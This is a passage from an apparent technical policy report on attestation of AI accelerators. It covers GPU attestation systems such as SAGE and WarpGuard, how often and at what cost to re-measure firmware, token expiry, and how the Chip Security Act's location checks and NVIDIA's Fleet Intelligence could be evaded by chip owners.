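| Rewrites its instructions | 0.13 s | 75% | 10.0 s |
| Rewrites its instructions, with extra work to fill the waiting time | 12.4 s | 100% | 497 s |

None of the three versions is both secure and practical. The version with fixed instructions is open to the copying attack, and the 75% version leaves idle time that an attacker could use. The researchers consider the slowest version impractical. They believe NVIDIA could solve the problem with little or no hardware change by adding an instruction that clears the cache. A verifier could presumably also hide some of the delay by computing the expected answer before sending the random number.

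### What SAGE costs and what it trusts

After the initial check, SAGE adds less than 5% to the running time of GPU programs that take longer than 14.24 milliseconds. This excludes the time needed to encrypt data, which depends on the method the customer chooses. Copying data takes about 2.2 milliseconds longer per gigabyte.

The initial check adds proportionally more time to short jobs. In an earlier version of the paper, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) reported that the check took 757 million clock cycles, compared with 215 million for the large matrix multiplication that followed. A customer would therefore want to follow the check with a long job.

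SAGE protects against an attacker who controls the operating system and can run malicious programs on the GPU. It assumes that the GPU's hardware and firmware are sound, so it was not designed to detect the 11:00 alteration in the earlier example. The 2022 version also listed the GPU driver as trusted. The 2023 version does not, but it assumes that attackers cannot use undocumented features of the GPU.

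The verifier also has to know the exact GPU model and its clock speed, because a faster GPU could do extra work within the time limit. Ivanov and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable if the customer or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware. It would be a poor assumption if the verifier distrusts the machine's owner.

SAGE checks the GPU program before it starts and then relies on isolation to protect it. It does not examine what the program does while it runs, so it will not detect an attack that uses malicious input to exploit a flaw in the program.

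### WarpGuard: following a program's path

An attacker can misuse a program without changing its code, so every hash of the code still matches. When a program calls a function, it stores the address where it will continue afterwards. If the function writes more data to a buffer than the buffer can hold, an attacker may be able to overwrite that address and make the program jump to a different part of its own code.

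Control-flow attestation detects this by recording the path a program takes. The verifier prepares a graph of the permitted jumps between blocks of code, then checks the recorded path against it. Researchers had developed many such systems for ordinary processors before Guo and colleagues showed that the same kind of attack works on NVIDIA GPUs.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from NVIDIA, extended the method to programs that use a processor and a GPU together. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so recording each one separately would produce too much data. But NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the active threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time. WarpGuard therefore writes one 16-byte record for the whole warp. If the threads take different branches, it writes one record for each subgroup.

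WarpGuard also records which GPU program the main processor starts, where in the processor's code it does so, and with how many threads. The verifier needs this record because an attacker could substitute one approved program for another. For example, an attacker could make a robot with several approved AI models use one that rarely reports obstacles. The paths on the processor and the GPU would each look normal, so the verifier also needs a list of the GPU programs permitted at each launch point in the processor's code.

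### How much WarpGuard slows programs down

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 GB of memory for robots and similar devices. They compared recording every block of code with recording only the start of each function, which produces less data but can miss a deviation inside a function.

| Workload | Slowdown, recording every block | Slowdown, recording functions only |
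|---|---|---|
| SPECaccel, a set of scientific programs | 2.4 to 128 times (average 39.3) | 1.2 to 113 times (average 26.7) |
| Eight AI models for images | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |

The image classifier ResNet-50 handled 82.1 queries per second when WarpGuard recorded only functions, and 20.5 when it recorded every block. The researchers call the overhead moderate and consider some of these speeds suitable for small devices. In a datacenter, even the smallest slowdown measured for an AI model, 1.9 times, would require almost twice as many accelerators for the same work.

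Most of the delay comes from the general-purpose tools that WarpGuard uses to insert its recording code. These tools have to process each GPU program the first time it runs, so short jobs are slowed the most. One benchmark that normally takes 0.56 seconds spent 63.7 seconds on this step, while another that normally takes 17.8 seconds spent only 0.7 seconds. The slowdown for long datacenter jobs might therefore be smaller than the averages. On ordinary processors, built-in tracing hardware can reduce the recording overhead to less than 5%, but NVIDIA GPUs have no comparable publicly available feature.

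### What WarpGuard detects

WarpGuard was tested against only one attack, a reproduction of Guo and colleagues' attack, which overwrites a return address so that the GPU runs a function it should never reach. WarpGuard detected the forbidden jump. The prototype collects records from the main processor but doesn't check them, so a person has to compare each program launch with the permitted list. The argument that WarpGuard would detect substituted or altered GPU programs is therefore based on its design rather than a test.

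The prototype identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a 64-bit hash that is not designed to resist deliberate forgery. A real deployment would need a cryptographic hash.

WarpGuard trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's supporting software. The attacker supplies malicious input, such as false sensor data, to a flawed application. This is almost the reverse of SAGE, which distrusts the operating system but does not check the customer's program for flaws.

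WarpGuard does not detect malicious code that an attacker places in the GPU's data memory and then runs, or attacks that change a program's data while the program follows a permitted path. It also cannot yet handle GPU programs that AI frameworks such as PyTorch sometimes generate while running, because the verifier has no graph for them. The records stay in GPU memory for a short time before the processor collects them, and an attacker who has taken over the GPU program might find and alter them. Collecting them more often would reduce this risk but slow the program down further.

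### What researchers have tested on datacenter accelerators

| Approach | Hardware tested | Evidence for datacenter accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated hashing with locks | Two small embedded boards | None |
| RATA | A microcontroller on a reprogrammable chip | None |
| Layered measurement | A Linux desktop computer | None |
| SAGE | NVIDIA A100 | Tested, assuming that the GPU's firmware is sound |
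| WarpGuard | NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano | Argued, because its tools also support server GPUs |

Of these systems, only SAGE has test results from a datacenter accelerator, and it trusts the firmware that the attacker in the earlier example alters. FAARM, proposed for Arm's phone GPUs, would recheck that kind of firmware at the start of each session, but it was tested only in software emulation.

RATA would be difficult to apply to the main part of a GPU because it assumes that a device cannot run code from data memory, and Lindenmeier and colleagues note that NVIDIA GPUs can. It might better suit the small processors that manage a GPU, but only the chip's manufacturer could add RATA's circuit.

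Layered measurement could be useful sooner on the virtual machine that controls the accelerator. The GPU's kernel driver runs there, and NVIDIA's attestation report does not cover it. A tool like LKIM might detect changes to the driver in memory, but someone would first have to supply it with a description of the unmodified driver.

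## How often should an accelerator attest again, and what does that cost?

If the attacker in the earlier example altered the accelerator's firmware at 11:00 and restored the original at 11:10, a fresh measurement at noon would still match the reference value.

Checking more often would help, but not if the device only signs its boot-time hash again. The calculations below assume that every check recomputes the measurement from the device's current memory contents, that this takes almost no time, and that the attacker cannot interfere with it.

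### The chance of catching a temporary change

Suppose a device measures itself every T, and an attacker's alteration lasts for a time d, starting at a random point in the cycle. The device detects the alteration if a measurement happens before it ends:

`chance of detection = min(1, d / T)`

With hourly measurements and an alteration lasting ten minutes, the chance is 1/6, or about 17%.

An attacker who knows the schedule can avoid detection by tampering only between measurements. If the device measures itself on the hour, for example, the attacker can alter the firmware at 11:01 and restore it by 11:59.

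Random timing prevents this. If measurements happen independently at an average rate r, the average number during the alteration is rd, and the chance that there are none is exp(−rd). So:

`chance of detection = 1 − exp(−r × d)`

If measurements happen at random times, averaging one an hour, the chance of catching a ten-minute alteration is about 15%. Ten minutes is 17% of an hour, but the chance is slightly lower because random measurements sometimes fall close together. Knowing the average rate does not help an attacker reduce this chance.

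| Length of alteration | Hourly, attacker does not know the schedule | Hourly, attacker knows the schedule | Random, once an hour on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 17% | 0% | 15% |
| 50 minutes | 83% | 0% | 57% |
| 3 hours | 100% | 100% | 95% |

For a given rate of random measurement, the chance of detection depends only on the total time the firmware is altered. An attacker who alters it for ten minutes a day accumulates 70 minutes in a week, which raises the chance of detection to 69%. Catching a single ten-minute alteration with 95% probability would take about 18 random measurements an hour.

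Whether hourly measurement is worthwhile depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker stealing a model could copy the entire 141 GB memory of an NVIDIA H200 over a 10-gigabit network connection in about two minutes. Hourly measurement would probably miss the theft, and detecting it afterwards would not recover the model. An attacker who needs altered firmware to stay in place for days, for example to keep reading customers' prompts, is much more likely to be caught.

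Random measurement takes longer to detect a change that the attacker leaves in place. Hourly measurement detects it after 30 minutes on average and 60 at most, whereas random measurement takes 60 minutes on average and has no maximum. An operator could measure every hour and add some measurements at random times.

### Records that outlast the change

If the device keeps a lasting record of changes, such as RATA's time of last write or Caliptra's journey measurement, a later check would reveal an alteration however briefly it lasted. A check at noon, for example, would reveal a change that lasted from 11:00 to 11:10. The interval between checks then affects only how long the verifier takes to find out.

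A record of changes can reveal what happened between checks only if it survives until the next check and covers the kind of change the attacker makes. Caliptra's journey measurement covers only official updates. SPDM events could replace polling, but only for changes the device detects.

### Measuring now and reporting later

A device that cannot record every change can still measure itself more often than the verifier contacts it. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, describe such a scheme for small unattended devices:

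1. At scheduled times, the device hashes its memory.
2. It stores the time, the hash and a message authentication code over both. Only the measuring code can read the key for that code.
3. The verifier occasionally collects the stored entries and checks them.

The entries can stay in ordinary memory because malware cannot forge them without the key. Malware can delete or damage them, but a missing entry is a sign of possible tampering.

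ERASMUS needs a clock that software cannot change. Otherwise, malware could wait until the device had measured it, delete the record of that measurement, set the clock back and remove itself. The device would then measure clean memory at what appeared to be the same time.

The detection formulas still apply, with T as the time between measurements rather than between collections. A device that measures itself every ten minutes and reports once a day would catch any alteration lasting at least ten minutes, though the verifier might learn of it a day later. The device needs room for a day's 144 entries, because it overwrites the oldest when storage is full.

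ERASMUS can also vary the interval between measurements, using a secret random sequence with a minimum and a maximum. The minimum helps an attacker who can tell that a measurement has just finished, perhaps from a pause in the device's work. If the minimum is 30 minutes, the attacker has at least that long before the next measurement.

On a small board with a 1 GHz processor, measuring 10 MB of memory took 285.6 milliseconds, while collecting stored results took 0.015 milliseconds. With ERASMUS, the device still has to hash its memory, but it can choose when. Carpent and colleagues suggest that a device with urgent work could abandon a measurement and try again later. Malware could also abandon measurements, so the verifier would need to judge whether each interruption was justified.

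ERASMUS was built for microcontrollers and small boards. An accelerator would need an equivalent protected key and clock, and its measuring code would have to be safe from the firmware it measures.

### How long a result stays good

After a verifier accepts a report, the relying party may use the result many times. In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues describe a limit that the relying party applies whenever it acts, not just when it first receives the result:

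`time of action − time of result < limit`

Suppose the limit on a result's age is one hour, the verifier issues a result at 12:00, and a key server opens a connection to the accelerator at 12:50. The key server should stop relying on that result at 13:00, even if the connection stays open. The verifier can also put an expiry time in the result. If the verifier's and key server's clocks disagree, the verifier can state a duration instead, which the key server can count from the time it forwarded the evidence.

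A measurement may already be old when the verifier issues a result based on it, and it keeps aging until the result expires. If a device measures itself hourly and its attestation results last eight hours, a relying party could be acting on a measurement almost nine hours old.

The interval matters more for some decisions than for others. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studied a roadside unit that decides whether to change a traffic signal for an approaching emergency vehicle. The unit's integrity evidence had to be no older than the time the vehicle would take to arrive. This requirement ruled out a quarter of the combinations of conditions considered, always because the evidence was too old rather than because the decision was too slow. Changing the interval across the range the verifier allowed had about as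 much effect as making decisions five times slower. An operator can shorten the interval without buying new hardware.

Expiry alone does not remove a key that an accelerator already holds. RFC 9334 mentions a stronger measure for malware that stops a machine from restarting, a protected timer that forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. On an accelerator, this timer would interrupt the attacker's work, but a verifier outage could also stop an honest customer's job.

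### What one check costs

Most of the available timings are for signed reports over stored values. Hashing the firmware again is a separate task, and hashing all of a GPU's memory is a much larger one.

| Source | Operation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *EnclaveX* | Complete attestation of an Intel TDX virtual machine and one H200 | 1.16 s on average |
| *TPM-Attest* | Repeat attestation of a Linux desktop | 2.98 s on average |
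| *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance* | Verification of a report from Amazon's Nitro system | 4.8 ms or less in 95% of cases |

The GPU figure comes from *EnclaveX* (2026), which timed 100 attestations. Each included collecting evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU, checking it and returning the result. A production system might take longer. The verifier in this test ran on the same server, so there was almost no network delay. It also skipped any GPU measurements it did not recognise and, because the processor was a pre-production model, one of Intel's signature checks.

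The virtual machine waited 1.16 seconds for an answer, but the GPU may have stopped working for much less time, or not at all. *EnclaveX* does not separate the GPU's share of that time from the processor's, or report how attestation affects a job that is already running. An operator could measure that effect by requesting attestation reports during a job and recording any slowdown.

In its desktop test, *TPM-Attest* (2026) found that a first attestation took 15 seconds, mostly to read and process a log of about 8,000 files. Repeat attestations needed only the new log entries, so they took 2.98 seconds, of which the TPM's signature took 2.1. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) timed only the verifier's work, which involves little more than checking signatures and comparing values.

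Hashing the firmware again adds time, depending on the firmware's size and the processor that hashes it. For example, 50 MB of firmware would take 1.4 seconds at the speed of the ERASMUS board, or 50 milliseconds on a processor that hashes 1 GB a second. If a separate security processor did the hashing, the rest of the accelerator could probably keep working.

### Hashing all of a GPU's memory

However fast the hash function is, the GPU has to read its memory before it can hash it. The H200 has 141 GB of memory and an advertised bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second, so the minimum time is:

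`141 GB ÷ 4,800 GB per second ≈ 0.029 seconds`

Newer accelerators have more memory but also more bandwidth, so their minimum is likely to be similar. Reaching it would require the GPU's main cores to hash many blocks in parallel, and the verifier would have to trust the program running on those cores. Other ways of hashing the memory are slower:

| Illustrative method | Speed | Time for 141 GB |
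|---|---|---|
| Read at full memory bandwidth, with no time for hashing | 4.8 TB/s | 0.029 s |
| Send to the main processor over PCIe 5.0 | 64 GB/s at most | 2.2 s |
| Hash on a small security processor | 1 GB/s, assumed | 2 min 21 s |
| Hash at the speed of the ERASMUS board | 35 MB/s | 67 min |

At the slowest speed, the device could not finish one hourly measurement before the next was due.

A hash of the working data would also be hard to interpret. A model's weights stay the same while it answers prompts, so the verifier could check them against a reference value. During training, the weights change at every step, so the verifier would have no reference value unless it repeated the calculation. For most customers, it makes more sense to hash the firmware often and leave out the working data.

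### Ten thousand chips in one training job

A pause that hardly matters on one chip can be expensive in a large training job, where chips regularly wait for each other's results. Suppose N chips each pause for a time c once every T, all at different moments, and each pause holds up the whole job. The share of time lost is about:

`lost share = N × c / T`

With 10,000 chips, hourly checks and pauses of 10 milliseconds, the job loses 100 seconds an hour, or 2.8%. To keep the loss below 1%, each pause would have to be shorter than 3.6 milliseconds. Pauses of two seconds would make hourly checks impossible, because they would total 20,000 seconds and an hour has only 3,600.

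These figures are illustrative, and the formula gives a worst case. It assumes that the chips synchronise so often that each pause delays the whole job and the delays add up. If the chips instead waited for each other only after every five seconds of work, about 14 of them would pause during each step, but the job would wait only for the slowest one. A 10-millisecond pause would then take up 0.2% of the running time, and a two-second pause about 29%. Many training jobs probably fall between these two cases, since some groups of chips exchange data much more often than others.

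The simplest remedy is for all the chips to pause at once. The number of chips then drops out of the formula:

`lost share = c / T`

| Illustrative arrangement | Loss with 10 ms pauses | Loss with 2 s pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Different moments, constant synchronisation | 2.8% | Job cannot keep up |
| Different moments, synchronisation after every 5 s of work | 0.2% | 29% |
| All chips at once | 0.0003% | 0.06% |
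| Check runs without pausing the chip | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The chips don't have to start at exactly the same time. If their 10-millisecond pauses are spread over one second, the loss is still only about 0.03%. Measuring all the chips together also stops malware from moving to a chip that has just passed its check. The verifier should choose the moment at random, or the attacker could restore every chip beforehand.

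For groups of small devices, Carpent and colleagues recommend a staggered schedule that keeps most of the group available. This suits accelerators that answer customers' prompts independently, but it is a poor choice for synchronised training, where a pause on one chip holds up the others.

A security processor could hash the firmware while the main cores keep running the job, which would avoid a pause but use a little memory bandwidth. If a chip has to pause, the operator could schedule the check for when the job is already stopping to save its progress, though an attacker may be able to predict that moment.

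### Sending the reports to a verifier

Measuring every GPU in a large cluster simultaneously produces thousands of reports at once. Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, accepts up to eight GPUs per request (Intel, 2026), so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need at least 1,250 requests. Intel limits the service to 1,000 requests every five minutes, so the cluster could not submit them all together. Hourly checks would fit within the limit if the requests were spread out. The chips could still measure and sign at the same moment, then send their reports at different times.

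Intel passes the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service and returns no result if that service is unavailable. Intel recommends retrying, but warns that the verifier's random number may expire if the delay is long. Customers can run the GPU verifier locally, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status.

A relying party has to decide what a missing report means. If it checks hourly and allows 30 more minutes for outages, a dishonest host can leave up to 90 minutes between reports. The host may be able to cause delays easily. Google Cloud notes that a host can restrict how often its guests use AMD's security processor, which signs SEV-SNP reports.

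More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Checking 10,000 GPUs hourly means 240,000 checks a day. If one in 100,000 failed for a harmless reason, the operator would have two or three false alarms a day. Stopping a synchronised job each time could cost more than the checks themselves.

### What deployed services do

NVIDIA presents attestation mainly as a step before work begins. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event" and says it adds no delay to individual prompts. In a Google Cloud test described in CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the client also attested the virtual machine and then the H100 before uploading its workload.

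Services differ in how long their results last. Microsoft's Azure Attestation issues signed results, called tokens, that are valid for eight hours, so a key server that accepted any unexpired token might release a key at 16:00 based on a report from 09:00. Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) specifies that each token has an expiry time, after which nobody should accept it.

Google's Confidential Space, a service for running programs on sensitive data, renews its results more often. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, software in the virtual machine fetches a new default token every hour. The measurements in a new token could still date from boot, so we can't assume that the service catches ten-minute alterations at the 17% rate calculated above.

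Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are working on a common format for attestation results that cover a TDX virtual machine and its GPUs on Azure. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a draft with a stated expiry date of 22 November, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) state that a result describes the system only as it was when the evidence was collected. They assume that the trusted components stay the same after that. Adding a GPU while the virtual machine is running would break that assumption, so the system has to block it. Any update to the result requires attesting everything again.

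The draft also has a relying party release secrets only if every component passes, so one faulty GPU would prevent the whole virtual machine from getting a new key. Kostal and colleagues also assume that GPUs do not share confidential data directly over links such as NVLink, which rules out the usual way of training a large model on several GPUs.

A customer who wants regular checks will probably have to arrange them. The most practical approach is to issue keys or access permissions that expire after, say, an hour, and renew them only after a new report with fresh measurements. This gives the operator a reason to keep attesting and limits how long an accelerator can keep getting new data after it stops passing attestation.

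## What does the gap mean for rules enforced on AI chips?

A customer can stop sending keys to an accelerator that fails attestation. Some governments and researchers want to run similar checks on exported chips to find out whether a buyer has smuggled them to a forbidden country or broken a limit on their use. A failed check has less effect in this case, because a buyer who already has the chip, the software and the data may need nothing more from anyone.

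The proposals fall into four groups: location checks, expiring licences, limits on how chips are connected, and usage reports. RAND, a US research institute, described expiring licences and connection limits in a 2024 working paper. Only location checks are close to becoming law.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to tell whether AI chips have reached a forbidden destination. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, so the details below may change. They come from a version that Huizenga (2026) proposed in June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

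Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported datacenter AI chips. It could choose among several:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic attestations by a US company, or another entity Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server;
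- anything else that Commerce finds convincing.

"Attestation" here means a company's statement, not a signed report from a chip. The Commerce Department could therefore carry out the Act without measuring any firmware. The bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 was stricter and would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days.

The June version has no provision on firmware updates. It does not set an interval for repeated checks or require a chip to recompute its measurements. It allows but does not oblige Commerce to require reports of attempts to disable or deceive a mechanism. The committee's March version made those reports compulsory, according to the passage quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Neither version distinguishes tampering before start-up from tampering afterwards.

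Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" inspections might be predictable, which would give an owner time to move evidence off-site. Measurement schedules have the same weakness, and random timing fixes both.

The Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, so a location check would probably have to use the keys and processors already in the chips. The Act also does not cover ordinary processors or network switches, although the host processor runs the GPU's driver and any monitoring software.

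### What a timed reply proves

In a location check based on timing, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to go both ways:

`greatest distance = reply time × 200 km per ms ÷ 2`

A reply that takes 3 milliseconds over fibre puts the chip within 300 km of the server. Radio links are faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would assume 300 km per millisecond, which extends the limit to 450 km. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer than it is.

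Subtracting the chip's signing time gives a tighter limit on its distance, but this is risky because the verifier may overestimate that time. If the verifier allows 5 milliseconds and signing takes only 1, the chip could be 400 km farther away than calculated.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring datacenters apart. Under the Act, the checks only need to show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country, so 20 miles should be enough except near a border.

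Location checks withstand the time-of-check to time-of-use gap better than most rules because at runtime they require only that the signing key has never left the chip. Suppose the owner alters the accelerator's firmware at 11:00, as in the earlier example. The altered firmware still cannot make a reply arrive sooner than physics permits. It can defeat the check only by copying the key, which would let a computer near the server answer for a chip in another country.

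### Licences, connections and reports of use

The chip's maker or a government can sign a licence with an end date, after which the chip slows down or stops. Smugglers who cut an unaltered chip off from the renewal service could use it at full speed only for the rest of the licence's term, perhaps 30 days. The chip needs a clock that the owner cannot stop, or a counter that keeps its value without power.

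Licensing is vulnerable because the chip itself enforces the licence. If the owner alters the firmware to skip the licence check, refusing to renew the licence has no effect. Expiring keys for a confidential model don't have this problem, because the server withholds a key that the accelerator doesn't already have.

Connection limits would let a chip open fast links only to listed partners, to stop a buyer from combining many small purchases into one large training cluster. If hardware locks the list until the next reset, a boot-time measurement that covers both the list and the lock is enough against software attacks. If firmware approves each new link, that firmware has to be sound every time a link opens. A verifier should check the lock as well as the list, as Fabricked showed.

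Usage reports are the most demanding. A location check cannot show who is using a chip, as Voltgrid News points out, so it would miss a company in a forbidden country that rents computing time remotely. A chip could count its operations or record which programs it ran, but the report has to be accurate for the whole period it covers. An owner who alters the firmware for one hour can leave that hour out of the report, then restore the firmware before the next attestation.

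| Rule | Needs to hold at boot | Needs to hold while the chip runs |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip is genuine and its key has a valid certificate | The key has never left the chip, and the chip answers each new request |
| Expiring licence | The chip starts approved licence-checking code | That code is unaltered when the licence expires, and the clock or counter is right |
| Connection limit | The chip loads the approved list and locks it | The lock holds, or the firmware that approves links is unaltered |
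| Report of use | The chip starts approved counting code | The code counts everything, and nobody resets or edits the total |

Under the proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a separate processor would monitor the accelerator and enforce such rules, and both would sit inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Changing the accelerator's main firmware should therefore not disable the rules. But the rules could be updated, and after an update without a restart, a boot-time hash of the separate processor's code would be out of date. A record like Caliptra's journey measurement would let a regulator see which versions had run since the last cold boot.

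### NVIDIA's monitoring software

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool already combines attestation with location records. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs to use the tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it monitors more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs. The tool's records support audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

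As NVIDIA describes it, a program on the host computer, called an agent, obtains measurements from the GPU "at run time", the GPU signs them with its own key, and NVIDIA's verification service compares them with reference values. These checks run daily or on demand. As with NVIDIA's "runtime measurements", it is unclear from the phrase "at run time" whether the GPU hashes its firmware again. Even if it does, an owner who knew the time of the daily check could tamper between checks.

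Several other limits matter if the owner is dishonest:

- Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The tool monitors Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and H200 without attesting them.
- It applies to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*. An owner running without that mode's protections probably has more ways to interfere.
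- An administrator installs the agent and can remove it with a single command.
- The agent's code is public, so an owner could run a modified copy. NVIDIA describes device signatures for the integrity measurements but not for the figures on utilisation and power, which a modified agent could presumably falsify.

NVIDIA says its checks confirm that each GPU's configuration is up to date. It does not mention a record of firmware changes between checks, or any way to detect tampering after start-up other than the checks.

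A valid attestation report also identifies a chip but doesn't show where it is. Suppose an owner registers a GPU at a datacenter in Johor, Malaysia, and later ships it about 2,600 km to Shenzhen. The owner leaves a modified agent running in Johor, which forwards each request to Shenzhen and returns the GPU's answer. The signature, random number and measurements in that answer are all genuine.

Timing could expose this, because the detour adds at least 26 milliseconds. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence does use communications latency. But if the server times a reply from the agent, it measures the distance to Johor. The detour would show up only in a reply that the GPU has to sign, and the signing must be quick and regular, or variation in signing time will hide the extra 26 milliseconds. A complete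 attestation of a GPU and its virtual machine took more than a second in the *EnclaveX* test, so an ordinary attestation report is poorly suited to this measurement.

NVIDIA also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites, which would reveal that a GPU had left Johor if the inspectors checked serial numbers. It has not announced when the new requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse.

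### When the owner is the adversary

In confidential computing, the customer holds something the operator wants, such as a model's key, and can run the work elsewhere if an attestation report looks wrong.

A regulator has neither advantage. The owner controls the host, can open the chip's case in private, and has months to find a method that works. The owner can also buy spare chips and destroy them while practising. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks such as Battering RAM from their threat models, but a chip's owner normally has physical access.

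A confidential virtual machine does not help much either, since the owner may be the customer as well as the operator. Many protections from earlier sections then depend on the person they are supposed to restrain:

| Protection | What it needs from the owner or host |
|---|---|
| Minimum firmware version | An owner who wants to pass the check enough to install the fix |
| SPDM notices of a changed measurement | A host that passes them on |
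| Secure Boot for the GPU's kernel driver | Someone other than the attacker in charge of the virtual machine |
| Caliptra's journey measurement | No cold boot before the regulator's next check |
| NVIDIA's record of debug tokens on network adapters | No reset before the next check |
| Fleet Intelligence | An administrator who leaves the agent in place and unmodified |

A reset is suspicious in a rented machine that should have run without interruption. But a chip's owner can restart it for many ordinary reasons, so a regulator who treated every restart as tampering would have too many cases to investigate.

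A few protections work even if the host is dishonest: the chip's signature over a new random number, AMD's version-bound keys, and the hardware that NVIDIA says prevents changes to loaded GPU firmware. All of them depend on the chip keeping its secrets and resisting physical attack. Shen and Qin's software attack on AMD's Milan processors shows that a chip may fail to keep its secrets even if no one opens it.

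### Is it enough to make evasion expensive?

Supporters of location checks have ordinary smugglers in mind. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers consistently declare a permitted destination, often in Southeast Asia, then reship the chips to China. The smugglers rely on exporters having no way to compare the declared destination with the real one. GeoComply has a commercial interest because it sells location verification, but the argument is reasonable. Today a reseller only has to falsify paperwork, but getting past even a simple timed check would take technical skill.

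The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA representatives told him the tracking was feasible, though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports both positions and adds that NVIDIA would not tell Reuters whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. Fleet Intelligence's use on 100,000 GPUs is good evidence that monitoring works at scale with cooperative owners, but little evidence about whether it would work with hostile ones.

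A determined state would be harder to stop. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, notes that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. By a rough calculation, this might cost little compared with the chips themselves. Suppose a physical attack takes a technician eight hours per chip. Ten thousand chips would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 technicians working for a year. At $100,000 each, the technicians would cost $4 million, while the chips, at an assumed $30,000 each, would cost $300 million. Exploiting a software flaw that worked on every chip would cost even less.

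Supporters can reply that this calculation leaves out the cost of developing the attack and the chips ruined in the process, and that the state still has to acquire 10,000 chips without an inspector noticing they are missing. The Act would let Commerce combine timed checks with site audits, so an evader might have to defeat both. It would also require Commerce to assess, within two years of enactment, how much it would cost to defeat the mechanisms at scale, which could settle much of the argument. If evasion costs about 1% of the price of the chips, as calculated above, the checks will mostly stop small smugglers.

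Other critics worry about the effect on honest owners. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location verification would add weaknesses that could compromise the systems the chips run, including those of US allies. Supporters can respond that the June text does not direct Commerce to require anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's security. When NVIDIA announced the monitoring tool, it said that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and that the software only reads data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concludes that NVIDIA could not switch off GPUs it found in China.

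These reassurances hold for a tool that only observes. They would be weaker for licences or connection limits enforced by firmware, because someone would have to update that firmware whenever an attacker found a flaw in it. Anyone who controlled the updates or stole the signing key could also change what the chip does. Owners therefore face a similar gap, because the firmware they inspected on delivery may not be the firmware running a year later.

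Caliptra's specification partly addresses the problem by requiring both the manufacturer and the owner to sign new firmware. The owner can block an unwanted update, but a dishonest owner can also block a security fix. The regulator could reject reports from a chip still running the old firmware, but the chip would keep working.
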